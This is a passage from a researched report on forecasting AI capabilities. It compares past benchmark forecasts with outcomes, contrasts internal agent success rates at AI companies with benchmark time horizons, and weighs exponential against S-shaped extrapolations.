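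The 39% is the share of tasks where a simple curve fits the scores after the fact, and fitting known scores is easier than predicting them. But some of the irregular tasks might look regular in a better experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on the same tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one team's models and followed a clean curve in the other's, but the teams had used different prompts and numbers of answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one team's models, because the losses of the other team's models covered too narrow a range.

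The text on which researchers measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, one training dataset looked better than another for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured it on code, the order reversed. Du and colleagues had found that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on a test, but this holds reliably only if the models were trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore recommends its method for comparing model designs, not for choosing data.

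Most of the predictions described here are for models that have only been pretrained. A forecast for a new reasoning model would also have to predict the effect of reward training, and the published tests of such predictions cover much shorter extrapolations.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

All these methods predict a score on an existing test, so they can forecast an ability only after someone has thought of it and written tasks for it. OpenAI needed programming problems that small models sometimes solved, Ruan and colleagues needed other models' results on the same test, and Snell and colleagues typically needed at least a few hundred training examples.

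Extrapolating a general capability score avoids the need for a particular test, but the predicted score is hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale, using the method behind the ECI, and found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, three years of progress would be about three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but they can't tell from the scale which tasks a model that much better could do. They can convert the score into a time horizon, which gives 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks), but this only predicts how long the tasks will be, not which kinds of work models will have learned.

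Researchers can write tests for abilities that no model has yet, such as planning a long project or carrying out a dangerous biological procedure, but every model will score near zero on them at first. Of the methods discussed here, only fine-tuning is designed for that situation. So far, researchers have tested it on four fairly simple tasks, predicting results for models trained with about two to four times as much compute.

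## How past forecasts of AI abilities turned out

The methods in the previous section predict a model's score from the results of other models. Forecasters can also use their own judgment and draw on what they know about budgets, new techniques and the companies involved. Enough of their forecasts have come due to compare them with what happened. The largest misses on benchmarks since 2021 were underestimates, but some forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. There is less evidence on whether forecasters can predict which abilities will come first.

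### Progress that outran the forecasts

In August 2021, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so models reached the level expected for 2025 about three years early. On MMLU, another of the benchmarks, the best score was 68%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

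The contest's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but that doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. However, the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier.

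Forecasts for the following year did well. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. He no longer underestimated progress on mathematics, though two results aren't enough to show that he is well calibrated.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). Its AI questions included three benchmarks and the date when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*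 gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same kind of model improving, so anyone who underestimated general progress would probably have missed all of them. The participants overestimated progress on climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

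Experts were still too cautious at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a panel's forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

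Luck may have contributed to this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get five or more right on about one set in twenty, and the question is based on the best score of any model on any set. However, the previous leaders had each solved only one problem.

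Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also underestimated progress, even though she had come third among the 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had raised her forecast to over 100 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

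Her revision depends on which trend continues. Starting from 12 hours, ten more months at METR's fastest doubling time (89 days) gives nearly 130 hours. The long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 35 hours, which is within her January range. METR's tasks could not measure horizons that long, so it is unclear how accurate either forecast was. The indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours mentioned earlier is above her January median and well below her March figure.

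GPT-6 Astra also seems to have exceeded expectations at reasoning without writing out any steps. Its 50% horizon when it has to answer directly is probably between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That would be well above the earlier trend, but the estimates are too rough to show how far above. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the testers added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without those, their main estimate was 2.5 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour.

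### Expectations that ran ahead of the results

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The same group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's concrete claims about 2025 and concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's least accurate forecast of abilities was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The estimated speed-up of AI research from using AI was also behind schedule, mainly because the AI Futures Project decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18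 billion.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. The group averaged across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about compute. Time horizons are the measure closest to the scenario's main argument, but the time-horizon graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected curve.

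The AI Futures Project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on pace. This judgment is weaker evidence, because the group was grading its own work and says that some of the claims were already true at publication. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes as reasonably good the earlier arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about three hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, if its uncertain 12-hour estimate is right. The aggressive scenario was therefore about half a year early, a much smaller error than the one on MATH.

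Forecasts about driverless cars are an older and worse case. *The case for AGI by 2030* includes the complaint that Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away. Musk was selling cars, so his statements aren't comparable to a forecast made for a prize. But the repeated delays are consistent with the task, because a car that handles almost every situation can look nearly finished even though it can't drive without supervision until it also handles the rare ones.

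### Which abilities came early and which came late

In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters misjudged the pace of progress by different amounts for different abilities. Mathematics and exam knowledge came much earlier than expected, and recognising actions in videos came somewhat earlier. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast in classifying pictures that someone had subtly altered to fool the model. If every ability had arrived in half the expected time, a ranked list of them would still have been correct, but uneven errors can make the order wrong too.

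The survey of 421 people that Cotra did well in allows a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports these results for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
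| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

As forecasts of pace, these were mostly good. They did less well on order. The forecasters expected models to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified that year but to remain far below that on Cybench. Models passed 80% on both, and Cybench finished slightly higher. (Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the order in which tests pass a given score is something one can forecast and check.)

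The survey also asked about risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons would rise from "medium" to "high", but it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats, and Epoch AI's review reports no evidence that they were wrong. But a "high" rating required only that models give meaningful help to people with basic training, an easier ability that the forecasters underestimated while concentrating on the invention of new threats.

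*AI 2027* correctly predicted that specialised coding agents would take off in 2025 while general personal assistants, which might order food or go through a budget, would struggle to find users. It was less accurate about what would come after coding. In the scenario, the leading company's new model at the end of 2025 is great at helping with AI research. Actual models helped a lot with the coding but less with the rest of the research.

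Surveys of AI researchers are a poor guide to the order in which AI abilities will arrive, because small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years earlier than the date for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap is reasonable, since automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But even for a single milestone, different wording can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a ranking of milestones by these dates partly reflects how the survey described each one.

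In these examples, most of the abilities that came early involve problems with a definite answer, where one success is enough. Those that came late mostly require reliability in unusual or hostile conditions, or judgment about what to do next. This fits the earlier evidence that training by reward works best where programs can check answers. But such patterns are easy to find afterwards, and this one has exceptions. Scores on SWE-bench Verified came in below forecast, even though programs can check the answers and developers worked hard to improve their scores. Progress on recognising videos in 2022 doesn't fit well either, because it had little to do with training language models by reward.

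### Where the errors came from

Some of the errors come from the way people choose benchmarks. A new benchmark is useful only if current models do badly on it, so researchers look for tasks that those models fail. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was far too hard for existing models. But a low score is weak evidence about how much models must improve to succeed.

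Scores also rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose capability grows by one unit every year in the formula behind the ECI, with α = 1. A score that starts at 5% will then rise to 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89% over the next five years. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line gives a forecast of about 28% after three years, when the score will be 51%. Extending the fourth year's gain gives 97% for the fifth year, when the score will be 89%. Straight-line forecasts are therefore too slow for new benchmarks and too fast for nearly saturated ones.

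This may explain part of the contrast between Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which started the year at 35% and 72%. Some forecasters reasoned that SWE-bench was on the steep part of its curve and would soon reach about 90%. In its review, Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions held scores down, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the questions. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a forecast of 88% may have been above what a model could legitimately score.

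Extrapolation also fails when forecasters choose the wrong trend. In 2020 Cotra built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive, which depended on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the model assumed progress of about 30% a year, while the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes about 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and about 243 times at the second. The 30% estimate came mainly from a study of an image recognition task that was already easy, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. The model's forecasts of spending and of computing power per dollar were close, but this error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make its overall forecast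 wrong.

Even so, on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result is weaker evidence that the rule works for fast-moving benchmarks.

Forecasts of AI progress can be too slow because they miss the jump a new method brings, or too fast because they mistake that jump for a new trend. When forecasters considered MATH in 2021, the available results came from models that didn't write out their reasoning or vote over many answers. Both techniques soon came into use, so the early scores understated what language models could do with better elicitation. In 2025, forecasters already knew about reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and some expected too much of it. *My AGI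 timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* notes that the faster growth in horizons that year could have been a one-time jump with the release of o3, followed by growth closer to the old rate.

Finally, a vague question can leave a forecast without a clear result. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI systems wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new AI-generated proofs, she decided the prediction had failed, but when she reviewed her forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 may be even harder to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes one condition, that such systems match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, but what would meet it is open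 to interpretation.

The longest public record comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that has graded 69 of its own forecasts made since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit and 57% if they get half. The difference is larger for the ten forecasts from 2025, which included two hits and five partial hits, for a rate of 20% or 45%. According to the report, its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early.

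### How well AI models forecast AI progress

AI models might forecast better than people, since they can read far more of the research. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models on CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The main results cover advances made public after each model's training data ended, so the model had to predict them.

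The models were fairly good at choosing which of four technical approaches would work. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time and the weakest model 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. But when the models predicted whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, they were right only about 45% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. The false claims were often slightly altered versions of true ones. In one pair of questions about opioid drugs, GPT-5.4 rejected the real result and accepted the altered one. These questions therefore test a model's ability to foresee the details of a result more than its sense of the general pace of progress.

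The models also predicted dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias, but even a perfect forecaster would show some of it, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. An advance that might have come at any time between 2025 and 2030 enters the test only if it came early, so a sensible guess in the middle of that range counts as late. GPT-5.4's training data end in August 2025, so all the events new to it fall within about seven months. This short window is also why a rule that always gave the average date scored 0.86 out of 1 on timing, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.27.

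One forward-looking question avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, the researchers asked models to predict when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted. This is the same kind of error people made about MATH, though a single published example can't show how common it is.

The models predicted the timing of AI advances better than that of advances in other sciences. Their average score of 0.48 for AI is equivalent to being off by about seven months every time, while their score in physics is equivalent to being off by about 14 months. On a set of 100 AI-related advances, human participants given the same background material were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, the participants took the test after many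 of the events had happened, and some may have half-remembered events even though they were told to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also the oldest OpenAI model in the study, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat GPT-5.4.

On ordinary world events, AI models come much closer to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an error score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, finds AI systems better than the public but worse than the best human forecasters. The difference from CUSP may arise partly because many questions about world events have a useful base rate, such as how often a government falls within a year of an election. A claim about one new scientific result usually has no such history,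 and the altered claims in CUSP differ from the true ones in details that a base rate can't capture.

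## What observation of AI at work shows

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers chose and prepared. At work, people ask agents for things that nobody designed as a test, often in a short message, and then decide whether to use the result. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' employees gave them. Agents do much worse on these tasks than benchmark trends suggest, but part of the gap comes from differences in measurement, and OpenAI's figures also show fast improvement.

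### What the companies measured

OpenAI's first data, from September 2026, cover January to July. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task succeeded. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours work that is easy to check. Tasks completed with human help could also count as successes, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention.

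The November update extends the data to October, uses a revised method, and reports how often agents succeeded on their own. OpenAI found that their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, the company had announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the success rates in the update, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI gave no success rate for it.

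Success depends heavily on the kind of work. This table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from the full report, as cited in two articles, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
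| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Google published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant speedup in the AI research process as a whole, although agents are taking over some parts of it.

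Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate, which covers only tasks that people chose to delegate.

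### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' data into time horizons and estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then uses ECI scores to estimate the 80% horizons on METR's tasks, which come to roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

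The six- and nine-hour figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models should do better than Mythos Preview, so 15 is probably too low. But getting from 15 to 33 depends on a relation between ECI scores and horizons that nobody has checked at such lengths.

The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert on that project might need as little as a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 16-minute task on its scale could take well over two hours on METR's. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to about threefold and fourfold, so Naam is right that this difference alone can't explain them. But OpenAI's published definition refers only to the time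 "a human" would take, so the difference could account for anywhere from none to most of the gap.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate one picks. The horizons below come from drawing a logistic curve, like METR's, through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges.

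| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. These estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points, especially the 80% estimate, which lies far below the shortest tasks in the data. But OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and it is hard to reconcile with slow progress overall.

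### Why the 80% horizon is so sensitive

Some requests fail no matter how good the agent is, because they are impossible, too vague or dependent on a broken tool. Suppose a fixed share of requests fails for these reasons, and success on the rest falls with length as steeply as in OpenAI's October data.

| Share of requests that can't succeed | 50% horizon looks shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon looks shorter by a factor of |
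|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 2.2 | no length reaches 80% |

If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to account for this problem and writes that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But changing the assumed share of impossible requests by a few percentage points can change an 80% horizon severalfold, so the exact figure of 16 minutes deserves little confidence.

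The tasks people delegate also change from month to month. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of routine tasks and 25% of hard ones, and 80% of delegated tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 65%. A better model succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 35% of hard ones, and people respond by delegating more hard work, so that only 40% of tasks are routine. The overall success rate falls to 53%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task.

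OpenAI saw its researchers delegate longer and more high-level work during 2026, which would hide progress in this way. However, the researchers also used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, two of the things agents do best. OpenAI warns that the change in tasks may account for some of the rise in success, and its published figures don't show which effect was larger.

Naam's comparison is strongest as a warning against assuming that a model with a benchmark horizon of several hours can do a job of that length without supervision. It is weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability. The forecasters he criticises had partly anticipated the problem, and he acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a possibly large gap between benchmark times and real-world ones.

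### Trials with people

Company records show how often agents succeed but not whether people get more done with them. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar work with and without AI. The best-known attempt is METR's trial of early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

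With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. They used models from early 2025, and they knew their code unusually well, which left less for an AI system to contribute. But their mistaken impressions are a reason to be careful with surveys. When OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which is a measure of how highly they rate the agents rather than how much work the agents save.

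METR has since repeated the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) finds a material speed-up this time, but calls the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial will find no effect.

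Timing tasks separately can also understate the speed-up when agents work in parallel. A developer might use three agents at once to finish three tasks in two hours, when each would have taken one hour by hand. Each task would be recorded as taking twice as long, even though the developer finished all three an hour sooner. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the estimate from METR's raw data.

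AI help can also fall short because the person has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in virology. Four of those who could use language models (5.2%) completed the series, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The group with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the others, though even this difference could be due to chance.

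The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a larger share of the work. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 pursue research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

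Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone answers their question differently. Still, the outcome matches what OpenAI's staff describe. The Rundown AI reports that they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, but they also complained about agents' research judgment. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text agents produced.

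### What separates ability from use

Much of what an employee needs to know for a task is not in the request. Experienced staff know which test always fails, why a colleague rejected an idea last year and what counts as good code on their team. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the SWE-bench tests, and a lack of such context helps explain why. Agents already make good use of knowledge that is written down. OpenAI's researchers now take fewer technical problems to colleagues, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. Even without better models, agents should close more of the gap with experienced staff as companies give them access to more records. Knowledge that nobody has written down will be harder for agents to acquire, at least until models can learn from experience on the job.

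Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that succeeds at 99.9% will complete 90%. Better models should help most on long tasks, because halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can take at the same overall success rate.

However, accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. On the October curve for OpenAI, the 80% horizon is only about an eighth of the 50% horizon, so some tasks must be far riskier than others of the same length. This fits the range of success rates, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for serving models.

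Checking determines whether an unreliable agent is worth using. Suppose a task would take a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person spends c minutes on instructing it and checking the result. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected time is

c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T as long as c is below pT. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's 46%, delegation saves time if instructing and checking take less than 83 minutes. This may be why the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day in October at list prices, even though the agents failed at more than half of the longer tasks. An 80% horizon is the wrong threshold for work like this.

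The calculation assumes that people notice the failures. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Better models would make fewer such errors and could find some of each other's. But the remaining errors may be subtler, and someone will still have to look for them where a mistake would have serious consequences. The effort spent on checking may therefore fall more slowly than the number of failures.

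Unclear goals may be the most persistent obstacle. Lee points out that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree at the end about whether someone did the job well. A better model could ask sensible questions or guess what an ambiguous request means. If its users haven't decided what they want, it can't find out, but it could show them a draft and let them react. Choosing among goals also takes judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at that. Several OpenAI researchers think they still choose ideas better than the agents do, but one had "no confidence" that this would last.

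## Which future trajectories are plausible

Most forecasts of AI progress extend one of the trends described so far. They differ on whether the trend will continue at the same pace, slow down or speed up. For time horizons, growth is steady if each doubling takes as long as the last, slows if each takes longer, and accelerates if each takes less time. Runaway self-improvement is acceleration that AI systems sustain by themselves, by doing the research that produces better AI systems.

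Small differences between these assumptions soon lead to very large differences in the projected horizon. This table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, the upper end of Todd's indirect estimate for the best models of 2026.

| Assumed pace | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 20% longer | 120 hours | 290 hours |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
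| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, in two years the best models would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person eleven weeks of full-time work (at about 2,000 hours a year). If it doubles every 3.6 months, they would complete half of those that take two years. METR has recorded periods close to both rates.

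After only one year, slowing growth is almost impossible to distinguish from steady growth that started at the same pace. The first two rows differ by 10 hours, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Exponential and S-shaped curves

An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential until it gets fairly near its ceiling. Suppose a horizon of one hour starts out doubling every four months. After a year, it is 8 hours on an exponential curve and 7.5 hours on an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100 hours. After two years, the figures are 64 and 39 hours, and after three years, they are 512 and 84 hours. A good exponential fit therefore can't rule out a ceiling a few years ahead.

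Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the ceiling might be close. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The turning point, after which each month adds less than the month before, came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

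Later measurements don't fit the paper's curve. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR put the horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at about an hour and a half, and that of GPT-5, released in August, at about three hours. A turning point between those releases should put the ceiling between three and six hours. But Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

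The curve had fitted the older data very well, partly because of how the researchers measured the fit. They minimised the squared errors in the horizons themselves. An error of 10% is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon and 24 seconds for a four-minute one, so after squaring, the first counts 900 times as much. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for both. The S-shaped curve followed the last few models closely, and its errors on the early ones barely counted. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

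Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gains from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to reason at length. Each follows its own S-shaped curve over time, with fitted turning points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several such curves, with turning points spaced out in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last curve reaches its turning point. On this view, METR's straight line results from a series of separate inventions and will end when no new one follows.

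This version fits the data less well than the single curve, with an average squared error of 204, and its prediction is hard to test. A horizon keeps rising for some time after the turning point, and METR's tasks stopped being able to measure the best models a month before the predicted date. If horizons were still doubling every few months in 2028 without any new technique, that would be evidence against this version. But researchers constantly improve their methods, and a defender could call one of those improvements the next invention.

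Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show that the exponential forecasts are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their first curve fitted 15 models closely but was badly wrong about the next one, which supports their point about fragility. To choose between the curves, forecasters need to know what produces the growth and whether it can continue.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

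Scaling laws imply that steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. With the Chinchilla exponent from the first section, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. A developer can reach that level in three years if its compute grows fourfold every year, or in six if it doubles every year. Better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute, but only if researchers find them faster than before.

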